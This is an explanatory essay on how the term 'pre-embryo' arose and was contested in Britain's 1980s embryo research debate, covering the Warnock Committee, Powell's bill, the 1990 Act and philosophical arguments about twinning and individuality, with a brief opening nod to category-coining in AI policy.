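# The term "pre-embryo" in the British embryo research debate, and coined categories in AI policy

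## Embryo research in Britain from the first IVF birth to the 1990 Act

"Pre-embryo" is a name for the human embryo from fertilisation until about the fourteenth day, when a line of cells known as the primitive streak appears. British scientists and their allies used the word in the 1980s, while Parliament debated whether to allow experiments on human embryos, and they defended research only up to that age. Parliament permitted such research in 1990. People have disputed ever since whether the word helped to win the argument, and whether it did so fairly. People who write rules for artificial intelligence now coin categories too, the best known being "frontier model", for the most capable general-purpose systems. The embryo debate is an unusually well recorded case of a new category being used to try to persuade a legislature.

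### In vitro fertilisation and the first fifteen days

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, an embryologist mixes them with sperm in a laboratory dish, and a few days later the doctor places one or more of the resulting embryos in the womb. Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, was born in Oldham in July 1978 and developed from a single egg that her mother's body had ripened without drugs. Clinics soon found that they had better results with drugs that ripen several eggs at once. They could not reliably freeze eggs, so they fertilised most of what they collected. This often produced more embryos than they were willing to place in the womb, since each extra embryo raised the chance of twins or triplets. The remaining "spare" embryos had to be frozen, given to another couple, discarded or studied.

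Researchers could also fertilise donated eggs solely for study. Many people who could accept research on embryos that would perish anyway were unwilling to accept this, and the distinction recurred at almost every stage of the debate.

Fertilisation of a human egg takes about a day and produces a single cell, which first divides at around thirty hours. Further divisions produce about eight cells by the third day and a solid ball of sixteen or more by the fourth, without any increase in overall size. By the fifth or sixth day the ball has hollowed out into a blastocyst, which has an outer shell of cells that will help to form the placenta and a small inner clump, part of which will develop into the fetus. The blastocyst then implants by attaching itself to the lining of the womb and burrowing in. Implantation begins between the fifth and seventh days and ends at about the eleventh. On the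 fourteenth or fifteenth day the primitive streak appears along the future head-to-tail line of the body, and the cells begin to sort themselves into the three layers from which all later tissues develop.

A being has moral status if its life or interests matter morally for its own sake. It is wrong to destroy a being with full moral status for other people's benefit, but permissible if the being has none. The dispute over embryo research was largely about where an embryo a few days old belongs between these two extremes.

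*A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) identifies two positions that dominated the public argument. Opponents of research held that human life begins at fertilisation and deserves protection from then on, though not all of them argued from religion. Supporters gave the early embryo little or no status and argued that research might help with infertility and miscarriage. Both sides appealed to the embryo's potential to become a person. Opponents thought this potential already gave it a person's claim to protection, while supporters thought it showed that the embryo was not yet a person.

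### The Warnock Committee

In 1982 Robert Edwards, the Cambridge physiologist who had developed IVF with the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, publicly acknowledged that he had experimented on spare embryos. That year the government appointed a Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology.

Accounts of the public mood at the time differ. Kenneth Clarke, a health minister in 1982 and Health Secretary by 1990, told the Commons that there had been no wide controversy, or even wide knowledge of the issues, when ministers set up the inquiry (Hansard, 1990). The sociologist Franklin, who has worked through the health department's files, describes a good deal of vague suspicion about secret experiments and an anti-abortion movement that had been gaining strength since the early 1970s (*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, 2019). The movement's two main organisations were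 LIFE and the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC). Both accounts can be right, since many people were uneasy but no organised fight over embryos had yet begun.

The committee had sixteen members. Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher, chaired it, and Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, was the most senior scientist. Doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian made up most of the rest. Cavaliere counts around 300 individuals and organisations among the expert witnesses, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. The committee never published any of this evidence or explained how the evidence had shaped its conclusions.

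The Warnock Committee published its report in July 1984. Its main recommendation on research was that a new statutory authority should license work on embryos for up to fourteen days after fertilisation, a limit tied to the appearance of the primitive streak, and that anyone who went further should face prosecution. All the members supported IVF, but they split on research, and Franklin counts seven dissenters. Three opposed all research on embryos, while four would have allowed it on spare embryos but not on embryos created for the purpose. Nine of the sixteen members therefore supported the full recommendation, although later writers speak of a Warnock consensus.

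### Powell's bill

The first response from the Commons was hostile. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who was now the Ulster Unionist MP for South Down, had drawn a place in the annual ballot that lets a few backbenchers introduce their own bills. He used it to introduce the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The bill would prohibit anyone from creating or possessing a human embryo outside the body without authority from the Secretary of State, who could grant it only to enable a particular named woman to bear a child. Doctors could continue to provide treatment, and could even try untested procedures on an embryo if the aim was a pregnancy, but research that used up the embryo would be a crime.

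A petition supporting the bill gathered two million signatures in under two months. Norman St John-Stevas, who presented it, told the House that no petition had drawn so many since the Chartists of the 1830s and 1840s. The petitioners affirmed that the newly fertilised embryo is "a real, living individual human being". Powell, the most effective opponent of embryo research in that decade, did not argue in this way. "I do not appeal to a definition of the embryo", he said, and he thought it was probably impossible to settle when a human being becomes one. He rested his case on the revulsion that he had felt on reading the Warnock report and had since found to be widely shared.

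The Commons gave the bill a second reading, the vote on its general principle, on 15 February 1985, by 238 votes to 66, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985). Clarke and Norman Fowler, the Secretary of State for Social Services, both voted against it. The bill's supporters, like the scientists, had chosen their words with care. Just before the vote, a Conservative opponent began to complain that the title "Unborn Children (Protection) Bill" was misleading, and a supporter cut him off by moving that the House divide.

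The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) concluded a week later that Powell had probably destroyed whatever chance the Warnock report had of becoming law. The majority of 172 made that a reasonable conclusion, but procedural obstacles kept the bill from getting through its remaining stages.

Private members' bills compete for a small number of Fridays, when opposed business stops at 2.30 pm. On 7 June 1985 Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who had won the right to move a motion of his own choosing, asked the House to let the bill's remaining stages run past that time. But a motion to call a by-election takes precedence over other business, and the Labour member Dennis Skinner moved one for the Welsh seat of Brecon and Radnor. The debate that followed ran to more than 25,000 words, with two divisions, according to the contents list in Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985). Petitions came next,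 and Bowden did not rise to speak until 2.15 pm (Hansard, 1985), which left him too little time. Ken Hargreaves, another Conservative, tried to revive the measure in 1986 and complained that "the tactics of the minority" were defeating a huge majority, as Hansard records. He was very likely right about the majority, at least at that time.

### The voluntary authority, the campaign and the White Paper

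Embryo research was legal throughout this period. Clarke later reminded MPs, in a speech recorded in Hansard, that no law covered it and that a researcher could lawfully have tried to clone a person or cross a human being with an animal. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, chaired by Dame Mary Donaldson, to approve research projects and IVF clinics until Parliament reached a decision. The authority kept researchers to the fourteen-day limit, adopted the word "pre-embryo", and later renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority. It had no legal powers, but by April 1990 Clarke knew of no complaint about its work, and supporters of research could cite five years of self-regulation in their favour.

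Alarmed by Powell's bill, scientists, doctors, sympathetic MPs and patients formed a campaign group called Progress to make the public case for research. Families with a history of genetic disease were among its most persuasive allies, because researchers hoped to be able to test an embryo for such a disease before placing it in the womb. By the time of the final debate, the Medical Research Council had issued a policy statement supporting research, and the Royal Society had canvassed its 2,000 fellows and heard doubts from three.

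The churches were divided over embryo research. The Archbishop of York spoke in favour of it, and 700 clergy then wrote to MPs to dissociate themselves from him.

The government was slow to legislate, which suited the supporters of research. It published a consultation paper in 1986 and a White Paper (a statement of plans for legislation) in November 1987. The White Paper took no position on research. Instead, the government promised a bill with two alternative clauses, one allowing research under licence and one forbidding it, and a free vote between them, without party instructions. Meanwhile, IVF was becoming ordinary. Lord Skelmersdale opened a Lords debate on the White Paper in January 1988 by noting that well over 1,000 children had now been born in Britain through IVF (Hansard, 1988).

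### The free votes of 1990

Ministers introduced the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Bill in the House of Lords in November 1989. It contained alternative clauses on embryo research, and on 8 February 1990 peers voted by 234 to 80 for the one that allowed it. They rejected an amendment from Lord Jakobovits, the Chief Rabbi, that would have confined research to spare embryos, the position the four Warnock dissenters had taken.

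The Commons debated the matter on 23 April. Every member had received a plastic model of a foetus, and that morning the parcels covered half the floor of the Members' Post Office. The embryos under debate were too young to look anything like the models. The government was neutral, and Clarke and his deputy, Virginia Bottomley, set out the arguments on its behalf, but both made clear that they personally favoured research. Bottomley closed by quoting the Lord Chancellor, Lord Mackay, who had told the Lords that members should first understand the facts, and that the matter was then "entirely for moral judgment".

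At eleven o'clock MPs voted 364 to 193 against an amendment to take research out of the bill, according to the division lists in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1990). They then voted 362 to 189 to keep the clause as it stood.

The bill received royal assent on 1 November 1990 as the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. It created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license treatment, storage and research. Research projects had to aim at better treatment of infertility, better contraception, knowledge of the causes of congenital disease or miscarriage, or the detection of genetic and chromosomal abnormalities in embryos before implantation. No licence could allow anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak had appeared, which the Act treated as happening no later than the end of the fourteenth day.

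The Commons voted 238 to 66 against embryo research on Powell's bill in February 1985, and 364 to 193 in favour on the amendment in April 1990. Most of the 1990 majority had not voted on Powell's bill, and some had not yet been in Parliament. Only 304 members, fewer than half the House, voted on that Friday in 1985, compared with 557 in 1990, and the vote against research fell by just 45. Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock, the leaders of the two largest parties, appear in neither list in 1985 and both voted for research in 1990. Several dozen members did change sides, including John Major, Douglas Hurd, Michael Howard, John Smith, Donald Dewar, Paddy Ashdown and Charles Kennedy, all of whom had supported Powell. An explanation of the result has to cover both these converts and the much larger number who had not voted the first time.

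Michael Mulkay, a sociologist at the University of York known for his studies of how scientists talk and write, examined the debate in *The Embryo Research Debate* (1997). He asked why a Parliament that had seemed ready to outlaw embryo research in 1985 approved it by such a wide margin in 1990, and what part the two sides' language had played.

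## What "pre-embryo" meant and where the word came from

The people who used the word "pre-embryo" did not agree on what it covered. *The preembryo's short lifetime* (Ferrer Colomer and Pastor, 2012), a history of the term, quotes the usual British definition, which comes from guidelines that the Voluntary Licensing Authority issued in 1985. The authority proposed the name for "the collection of dividing cells up to the determination of the primitive streak". This definition describes a stage of development. For about two weeks, everything that has grown from the fertilised egg counts as a pre-embryo, and after that there is an embryo.

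Anne McLaren, who had sat on the Warnock Committee and now belonged to the authority, drew the line differently in 1986. She used "pre-embryo" or "conceptus" for everything that develops from the fertilised egg up to the end of implantation. She kept "embryo" for the small part that later becomes the fetus, which first becomes distinguishable when the primitive streak forms. Her distinction is partly about time and partly about whole and part, because most of the pre-embryo becomes placenta and membranes, and the embryo forms inside it from a few of its cells. In a letter to Nature in 1987 she put the embryo's share at less than 1 per cent of the tissue, and argued that it made no more sense to call the earlier stages embryos than to call them placentas.

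The American Fertility Society, the professional body for fertility specialists in the United States, published its own definition in 1986, written by its ethics committee. The definition covers the product of egg and sperm from fertilisation until the embryo's axis appears, a period the committee took to be fourteen days. The anatomist Kischer quotes it in *The Case of the Preembryo* in order to attack it. The committee was less exact elsewhere in the same report. According to the philosopher Irving (1994), in *"New Age" Embryology Text Books*, it listed the stages to regard as preembryonic as the zygote, the dividing cells and the early blastocyst. That list ends at about the sixth day and leaves the second week unclassified.

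Anatomists, by contrast, extended the term to later development. The third edition of the *Nomina Embryologica*, their international list of embryological names, added the word "preembryonic". A standard textbook criticised the list for extending the stage through neurulation, the folding in the third and fourth weeks of the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord. In *The Big Lie in Human Embryology*, Kischer (1997) reports asking several members of the naming committees how the word had got in, and none could tell him. A 2006 Spanish law limits the word *preembrión* to embryos in vitro, up to fourteen days after fertilisation, according to *The change of definitions in a multidisciplinary landscape* (Piciocchi and Martinelli, 2016).

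The definitions of "pre-embryo" disagree about an embryo in the womb on its thirteenth day. The Voluntary Licensing Authority would have called it a pre-embryo, because the primitive streak has not yet appeared. On a strict reading of McLaren's definition, it stopped being one when implantation finished, on the eleventh or twelfth day. Under the Spanish law it was never one, because it is not in a dish, and under the anatomists' usage it will still be one a week later. People in the British debate mostly ignored the gap between the end of implantation and the appearance of the streak. Minutes that Franklin found show that the Warnock Committee had itself treated the two as the same point in December 1983, when its members settled on "the completion of the implantation stage or 14 days".

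Embryologists already had names for most of this. "Zygote" means the single cell that fertilisation produces, and applies only until that cell divides. "Blastocyst" describes a form, the hollow ball. "Conceptus" covers everything that grows from the egg, including the placenta, at any point in pregnancy. The closest term to "pre-embryo" was "preimplantation embryo", which, according to Ferrer Colomer and Pastor, scientists commonly used before anyone wrote of pre-embryos. Strictly, the preimplantation stage ends about a week before the pre-embryo stage does, when the blastocyst begins to attach to the womb, but an embryo in a dish never implants, so for it the term has no natural endpoint.

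The more important difference is grammatical, since a preimplantation embryo is a kind of embryo, while a pre-embryo sounds like something that comes before one. Much of the later quarrel was about that prefix. The Spanish legislators made it less contentious by defining their *preembrión* as an embryo of a certain age.

### From Scientific American to the Licensing Authority

The earliest known use is American. Clifford Grobstein, a developmental biologist in California, published "External Human Fertilization" in Scientific American in June 1979. A federal advisory board had recently found embryo research up to fourteen days acceptable, but it had not used the word. Kischer reports that "preembryo" and "preembryonic" occur in Grobstein's article, alongside "preimplantation embryo", as do Ferrer Colomer and Pastor. None of them quotes a sentence that contains the words, and all three are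 hostile to the term, but Piciocchi and Martinelli, who do not object to it, also credit Grobstein. Kischer had earlier written that the American Fertility Society "promoted, if not invented" the word in 1986, so he was correcting his own account when he gave the 1979 date.

Grobstein, writing about public policy, asked at what stage a person exists. He concluded that work on embryos a few days old put nobody's rights at stake, because the marks of personhood had not yet appeared. According to Kischer, he also called these embryos "prepersons". The first known use of "pre-embryo" was therefore in an argument about what people may do to embryos, not in a laboratory report.

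Grobstein then seems to have forgotten the word. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor did not find "preembryo" in the statement he gave to the advisory board that September, in his articles of 1982 and 1985, or in a letter to Nature in support of research. They suspect that he had improvised it as a handy synonym. They also state that nobody else used it for several years, but British documents at least partly contradict this.

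At its first meeting, the Warnock Committee agreed that "embryo" would cover the period from fertilisation to the end of the eighth week of gestation. (Its report gives six weeks after fertilisation, which is the same point, because doctors count gestation from the last menstrual period.) In October 1983 the committee's secretariat circulated a discussion document, Paper 57, which repeated this decision but qualified it in brackets. Strictly speaking, Paper 57 explained, fertilisation produces a zygote, which passes through further stages before anyone can identify the embryo proper as a separate group of cells. But "this pre-embryonic period is very important", because development in vitro takes place then.

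Franklin, who found the sentence in the health department's files, thinks it was hastily inserted to revise the agreed definition, and suspects that "in vitro" is a slip for "individual". The insertion does look hasty, but the supposed slip is less convincing because the sentence makes sense as written. Scientists could keep human embryos alive in a dish only during those early days, so those were the days that mattered for regulating research. Nobody knows who wrote the sentence. McLaren is an obvious candidate for the source of the idea, but the discussion paper she prepared for the committee that autumn has never been found. The sentence uses only the adjective, to describe a period, and does not call the embryo itself a pre-embryo.

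McLaren did use the noun in a lecture that the Royal Institution published in 1984. She distinguished the "definitive embryo", which emerges after two to three weeks, from the early embryo, for which "the term pre-embryo is sometimes used". She described the term as already in use and did not claim to have coined it.

The historian Duncan Wilson has written that McLaren urged the use of the term. Warnock spoke about it more than thirty years after her report, at a conference held by the Progress Educational Trust, a charity of which she was patron. According to the charity's published account, she recalled that committee members had to be extremely careful about their words and had dropped the notion of a pre-embryo stage because it could suggest that the embryo was insignificant or did not exist before a certain point. Another member, David Davies, recalled in 1986 that the committee had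 not used the term in its deliberations at all.

These recollections are compatible if McLaren put the idea forward and her colleagues declined it. Wilson and Warnock would then both be right, and Davies, writing only two years after the report, may have remembered correctly that nobody debated the noun at length. The minutes cannot settle whether this happened, since they seldom record individual members' contributions. Warnock had been consistent in her account. In a 2008 interview, she told Franklin that the committee had avoided claiming that an embryo before fourteen days was completely different from one after, and "just told the story of the development of the embryo". The published report uses "embryo proper" but never "pre-embryo", so Kischer is wrong to list the Warnock Committee among the word's supporters.

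The Voluntary Licensing Authority made the word official. The authority's founders announced the new body in March 1985, a month after the Commons backed Powell's bill. In April Sir Andrew Huxley, the president of the Royal Society, wrote in New Scientist that people should distinguish the embryo from the "embryo proper" or "definitive embryo". By June the authority had issued guidelines that used and defined "pre-embryo", and Nature and The Lancet soon printed the word. The psychologist Penelope Leach wrote an explanatory note for the authority's first annual report. Part of the account of the authority's choice comes from McLaren, who described it to the researcher Patricia Spallone in a private conversation in February 1987. McLaren promoted the word so actively that many people still believe she invented it.

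Huxley's distinctions were not new, although Ferrer Colomer and Pastor hold that they were. "Embryo proper" appeared in the Warnock Committee's papers in 1983, and McLaren used "definitive embryo" and "pre-embryo" in a 1984 lecture. The vote on Powell's bill therefore cannot have produced the word "pre-embryo", but it may well have prompted the decision to adopt it. Ferrer Colomer and Pastor also argue that the redefinition came when research was about to become a crime, and this point about timing is harder to dismiss. The Medical Research Council's own response to the Warnock report, also from 1985, had taken "embryo" to mean a viable conceptus developed from a fertilised egg.

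The American Fertility Society's committee chose the same word at about the same time. Howard Jones, an IVF pioneer on the committee, later called it "a very fortunate choice", because the British authority had been selecting the same name in June 1985. His remark implies that the two bodies decided separately. The American choice can be explained without a British source, since Grobstein sat on the committee as its expert on embryos and several members relied on him for the biology.

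Grobstein's article contains the earliest known use of the term in print. No document connects it with the British usage of 1983 and 1984, and "pre-" is so common a prefix that two people could easily have added it to "embryo" independently. No one has identified who first used "pre-embryo" in Britain.

### The quarrel of 1986

The authority's guidelines drew little reaction in 1985. The argument began the following spring, when Davies wrote to Nature. He did not object in principle to scientists changing a name, and accepted that few people would mind if the research were uncontentious and the new term helped scientists understand it. But he argued that the people introducing the word knew very well that the research was contentious. He thought they were right to complain when hostile bills in Parliament described embryos as "unborn children", but said they were themselves "manipulating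 words to polarise an ethical discussion".

Davies had spent two years on the Warnock Committee with McLaren and was not a campaigner against IVF. He was holding her side to a standard that it had already applied to Powell's side.

McLaren replied in the issue of 17 April. She wrote that, as the only embryologist on the committee, she had been "wrong in not insisting on a logical and unambiguous term". She had missed the first meeting, at which the others decided to call every stage from fertilisation onward an embryo, but she did not offer that as an excuse. She argued that embryologists had traditionally reserved "embryo" for what forms when the streak appears, so the committee had departed from scientific usage and using the new word was a return to it.

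The authority published its first report later that month. The Spectator (1986) observed in a leading article on 3 May that even the Warnock Committee had talked of embryos, and that eminent embryologists were now supposed to have been wrong all their lives about what they studied. It accepted that the scientists sincerely believed the scientific case for the term. But it called the term "thoroughly dishonest" to the extent that they meant it to disguise the continuous development of human life from conception.

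Another correspondent, J. A. Kiernan, granted in Nature that such words might be scientifically precise, but objected to their use to foster "the delusion" that these few cells were anything less than a young fetus and placenta together. In October, during a Commons debate on another attempt to revive Powell's bill, "pre-embryo" was called a "humpty dumpty word", after the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Nature had pressed for embryo research from the start, but in 1987 it called the usage "a cop-out", a way of pretending that a public conflict would go away if scientists found the right term.

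There is strong evidence against McLaren's claim about tradition. Ronan O'Rahilly, of the Carnegie Laboratories of Embryology in the United States, wrote in Nature in 1987 that at the Carnegie collection "embryo" meant the human offspring throughout its first eight weeks. Bradley Patten, the author of several older textbooks, had likewise used the word for every stage after the zygote until about the ninth week.

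There is also evidence for McLaren's usage, some of it from her opponents. Irving quotes at length from successive editions of Keith Moore's widely used textbook, *The Developing Human*, to expose its inconsistencies. In both the third and fifth editions, Moore writes that the inner cells of the blastocyst give rise to the embryo. Part of an embryo can give rise to "the embryo" only if the word also has a narrower sense, the one McLaren wanted. Embryologists had long used the broad sense when naming a period of pregnancy and the narrow one when tracing which cells became what. McLaren could fairly say that the narrow sense was established, but she overstated her case by presenting it as the only traditional meaning.

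Even biologists who use "embryo" in the narrow sense do not need the word "pre-embryo". Scientists who worked with animals told an American government panel in 1994 that their fields never used the term. Mouse embryos also consist largely of cells destined for the placenta and membranes, and McLaren had made her name studying them. If the word had met a purely technical need, mouse researchers would have felt it first. Moore did adopt the term for his fifth edition in 1993, following the anatomists' list. When Kischer protested, Moore conceded that it was "inappropriate" and removed the noun from a later printing, but left "preembryonic" in place.

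### Whether its users meant it to persuade

Opponents were sure that the motive for the term was political. A. J. McEvoy wrote to Nature in 1988 that people in Britain had coined it precisely to escape legal restrictions on research, calling it a "lawyer's stratagem". In the British Medical Journal in 1989, the pathologist M. Jarmulowicz described its adoption on both sides of the Atlantic as "linguistic engineering" to make research more palatable to the public. Kischer held that Grobstein had invented it "for political reasons only". None of them produced a letter or minute in which a supporter admitted to such a purpose; they inferred it from the timing and from whom the word helped.

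Academic writers have sometimes made the same assumption. A Cambridge project, summarised by the research funder Wellcome in *'Pre-embryos' revisited* (2017), set out to ask how McLaren used the concept "as a rhetorical device", and so assumed from the start that she used it to persuade. The resulting thesis, Bigg's *Anne McLaren and the Human Embryo Research Debates in Britain, 1982–1990*, gives a fuller picture, in which McLaren layered scientific, clinical, legal and emotional arguments to build agreement and needed a language that could serve all of them. Bigg also interviewed scientists who had worked with McLaren. They repeatedly distanced themselves from the case they had helped to construct and described their part as simply passing on biological facts. These recollections are poor evidence of what anyone intended in 1985, because they were given decades later by people with reputations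 to protect.

Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian who served on the American Fertility Society's committee, denied that the committee had chosen the term to make research palatable. He told Jarmulowicz that he could not speak for the British authority but had been present at the decisive American meeting. The committee's stated reason was biological. The first cells to specialise are those that deal with the mother's body, and the beginnings of the embryo itself appear later, so the committee thought it right to keep the word "embryo" for those beginnings.

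It also attached a disclaimer to its definition, which was "not intended to imply a moral evaluation of the preembryo". But the committee did evaluate the preembryo in the same report, holding that it deserves more respect than human tissue and less than an actual person. It relied on the claim that there is not yet a single individual before the streak appears, since twins can still form. This doesn't contradict the disclaimer, because a committee can define a stage and then argue separately about how people should treat it. But a reader who finds the new name and the lower status in the same document will have trouble separating them, and McCormick himself thought the committee had evaded the question of status while appearing to have answered it.

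The British scientists chose the word deliberately when a better-known phrase was available, and they kept using it after learning, by April 1986 at the latest, that a former colleague considered it loaded. These facts are enough to support Davies's complaint. Jarmulowicz's charge requires evidence of purpose. It is reasonable to infer that purpose for the Voluntary Licensing Authority, given when it acted and what it existed to defend. The inference is weaker for Grobstein, who dropped the word for seven years and probably would not have done so if he had designed it as a weapon. McLaren may well have believed both that her term was more accurate and that it would help her side, in which case the question of which belief motivated her has no clear answer.

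## Whether the biology supports a separate category

A scientist can choose a word for its effect on an audience and still be right that it marks a real difference. The defenders of "pre-embryo" held that an embryo without a primitive streak differs in kind from one that has it, and that this difference affects what researchers may do. Their argument has the following steps.

1. Most of the cells that grow from a fertilised egg in the first two weeks go to form the placenta and membranes, and only a few form the fetus.
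2. Until the primitive streak appears, the embryo may still become two individuals, or none, so it is not yet an individual.
3. It has no nervous tissue, so it cannot feel anything.
4. Only an individual can have the moral status of a person.
5. Therefore the early embryo does not have the moral status of a person.

The conclusion follows from the claim about twins and the claim that only individuals can be persons. The fact about the placenta gives some support to the claim about twins. The embryo's lack of feeling is evidence about its status only if we add the moral premise that a being must be able to feel before it can have a person's claims.

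McLaren drafted the paragraphs on early development for the committee's report. Warnock (2001), who described coming to the committee with "a virtually science-free education", reprinted them in *Anne McLaren as Teacher*. They distinguish the embryo proper, whose first recognisable feature is the streak, from the cells that go towards the placenta and membranes. Occasionally two streaks form on one disc of cells, and McLaren wrote that this "is the latest stage at which identical twins can occur".

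McLaren's paragraphs contain no moral conclusion, but Warnock drew one in a later essay for the website BBVA OpenMind explaining why the committee had chosen fourteen days. Until then, she wrote, the embryo was "a collection of human cells which could not yet have any experiences", and twins could still split off. She concluded that researchers could use and destroy it if the work had a beneficial purpose.

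### Cells that become the placenta

Critics of the category accept that most of the early cells go to the placenta and membranes, but they object to treating those tissues as something other than the embryo. Tonti-Filippini (1989), in *A Critical Note*, compared them to milk teeth, which belong to a child until they fall out. Fisher (1991), in *'When did I begin?' Revisited*, added that the embryo makes these tissues itself, usually with its own genes and solely for its own benefit. He concluded that they must be organs of the embryo, because they are not the mother's organs, a tumour or a third creature living alongside mother and embryo.

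Even some philosophers on the other side accept the comparison with teeth. In *Sixteen Days*, Smith and Brogaard (2003) argue that no human individual exists until about the sixteenth day, but they put no weight on the fact that some tissue is temporary. They think it matters more that nothing in the early blastocyst yet determines which of the inner cells will form the embryo. Any of these cells, in the right position, could develop into an embryo in its own right. Fisher answered a similar point by saying that all the cells will end up somewhere in the one organism, even if it is not yet determined which organ each will help to build.

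A weakness of the comparison is that milk teeth grow in a child who already exists, whereas the outer cells of the blastocyst separate off more than a week before any part of the later body has taken shape. Damschen, Gómez-Lobo and Schönecker (2006) believe that human individuals begin at fertilisation, but they concede in *Sixteen Days?* that this early division of the cells poses "a serious problem" for anyone who regards the embryo as one individual. They leave the problem for discussion elsewhere.

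The proportion of cells, which McLaren stressed, does not settle the question. One can describe the blastocyst as an organism with a large temporary organ or as a supporting structure in which an organism will later form, and both descriptions fit everything an embryologist sees under the microscope.

### Whether something that can divide is already one thing

In a 1988 book, the Australian priest and philosopher Norman Ford made the fullest case that the individual begins when the primitive streak appears. He summarised the reasoning in a reply to Tonti-Filippini, also titled *When Did I Begin?* (Ford, 1990). He granted that an embryo has its own genetic make-up from fertilisation, but denied that this makes it an individual. Identical twins have the same genes and are two people, and every cell in a body carries that body's genes without being a person. Tonti-Filippini agreed that genetic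 uniqueness is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an individual, which defeats the simplest argument that the individual begins at fertilisation.

Ford asked instead how far back one can trace the same living body. When the fertilised egg divides, it shares its contents equally between two cells, and he held that it then ceases to exist, as an amoeba does when it splits. At the four-cell stage each cell is still totipotent, meaning that it could produce a complete offspring if separated from the rest. Ford regarded these cells as distinct living things inside a common wrapper, the zona pellucida. He also cited experiments in which researchers combined single cells from three mouse embryos and obtained one mouse, which cannot have begun as any one fertilised egg. He thought that a single body exists only once the streak has established a head-to-tail plan and twinning has become impossible.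 *Life Doesn't Begin at Conception*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, similarly compares the first few cells to marbles in a bag.

Part of this case rests on the mistaken inference that because an early embryo could become two individuals, it is not yet one. Patrick Lee and Robert George, writing in The New Atlantis in 2006, used the flatworm to show why this is a mistake. Some flatworms can regrow a whole body from a part. If someone cuts one across the middle, the front half grows a new tail, the back half grows a new head, and there are soon two worms. Before the cut there was plainly one worm, with one head and one gut, and it crawled and fed as a unit. People can argue about whether two new worms replaced the original or whether it survived as the front half, with the back half as its offspring. But the possibility of the cut is no reason to say that there was no worm beforehand.

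The same choices are open when an embryo twins. Lee and George think it more likely that the original embryo survives and the second arises from it, by a kind of asexual reproduction that humans are capable of only at this age. Damschen and colleagues also consider an even split, in which the original embryo ceases to exist when the twins begin. Either way, there was one embryo before the division. Most embryos never twin. Damschen and colleagues put the natural rate of identical twinning at no more than one in 400, and Kischer puts it at about one birth in 270. Tonti-Filippini pointed out that a person who was never a twin can trace a single line of development back to fertilisation, even if the embryo could have twinned.

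Peter's fate remains awkward for those who think he was a person. Lee and George quote the theologian Cathleen Kaveny's objection that human beings do not "split neatly into two twins with no loss". They reply, fairly, that she merely denies their position. But if Peter had a person's moral status, then an even split is a death that leaves no body and that no one has ever mourned. Damschen and colleagues accept this as "a fact about which there isn't much we can do". Someone who finds it hard to believe has a reason to doubt that Peter was a person, though that reason comes much more from how people think about death than from embryology.

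Smith and Brogaard recognised the difficulty that flatworms raise, and tried to meet it by listing twelve conditions for being a human individual. The first six describe a substance, roughly a single bounded thing that persists through change. The next four describe a system that has a covering, some protection from outside disturbance, a range of internal states it can tolerate, and its own means of returning to that range. The eleventh requires that the thing cannot divide of its own accord into two things that satisfy the first ten, and the twelfth excludes mere parts, such as a heart. A fertilised egg meets the first ten conditions but fails the eleventh, because it divides almost at once. Smith and Brogaard describe its immediate successors as a sticky bundle of cells that do not communicate, and say that even the blastocyst cannot restore its own stability as a whole. They conclude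 that the embryo meets all twelve conditions only at the end of gastrulation, the folding of the cells into layers that begins with the streak.

Damschen and colleagues objected that the condition about division begs the question. Neither adults nor embryos after gastrulation can divide, but the two sides dispute whether a human individual could once have had that ability. Smith and Brogaard come close to conceding the point. They write that one may still hold that a human being exists before gastrulation, as long as one accepts that people, like amoebas, flatworms and republics, can begin with a built-in capacity to split. They also claim only that their conditions are sufficient for being a human individual, not that they are necessary. The conditions can therefore establish that an individual exists by day sixteen, but not that none existed on day six.

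Defenders of a separate category claim that the embryo's cells do not yet work together, and this claim is much stronger for the second day than for the second week. The two-cell or four-cell embryo does look something like marbles in a bag. Lee and George reply that if its cells were really independent, each would regularly grow into an embryo by itself, so something must be restraining them. Damschen and colleagues cite research on mice suggesting that the sperm's point of entry influences which cells later become placenta. If so, there is coordination from the first day, but Lee and George acknowledge that other embryologists dispute those results.

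Later stages leave less room for doubt. On the third or fourth day the cells change shape and press closely together, the first step towards forming the blastocyst. By the sixth day the outer cells are secreting an enzyme that opens a site in the lining of the womb, and around the same time they produce substances that keep the mother's body from attacking the embryo. Ford held that purposeful activity among cells does not make them one organism, since a sperm boring into an egg acts purposefully while the two are still separate cells. That is true of cells that happen to meet, but the tissues of a blastocyst have different tasks, and the whole survives only if each performs its own. If cooperation of this kind makes an organism, one exists by the end of the first week, and the streak cannot mark its beginning because it appears a week later.

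Conjoined twins are a problem for both sides. Ford explained them as two streaks that develop partly as one. Kischer counts them as incomplete twinning after day fourteen, while Lee and George trace them to splits after day nine. If Kischer is right, a reduced capacity to divide outlasts the streak. Conjoined twins are also two people in one continuous body, so an individual does not need a complete boundary of its own. Smith and Brogaard have to say that such twins are two human beings but one substance, and they confine their conditions to normal development. Damschen and colleagues treat the membrane around the early embryo as evidence that there is one individual inside it, but the membrane is not obviously better evidence of this than the shared skin of conjoined twins, which encloses two.

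The dates of twinning are also less certain than they look. Embryologists have mostly inferred when twinning occurred from the placenta and membranes at birth, and Kischer estimates on this basis that 35 per cent of identical twins form during the first two rounds of cell division. *The timing of monozygotic twinning* (Herranz, 2013) criticised the model behind such figures. The model assumes that twins arise when an embryo splits after fertilisation, and that the timing of the split determines how the membranes are arranged.

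The possibility that an embryo may never become an individual adds little to the argument. McLaren noted that development stops if the inner cells fail to form, and that a great many embryos never implant. Fisher answered that fetuses, infants and children also die before they grow up, and nobody concludes that they were not individuals. Grobstein gave a better example, the hydatidiform mole, a fertilised egg that grows into abnormal placental tissue and can never produce a baby. This example shows that fertilisation does not always produce an individual, but leaves open whether it ordinarily does.

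### What an embryo can feel

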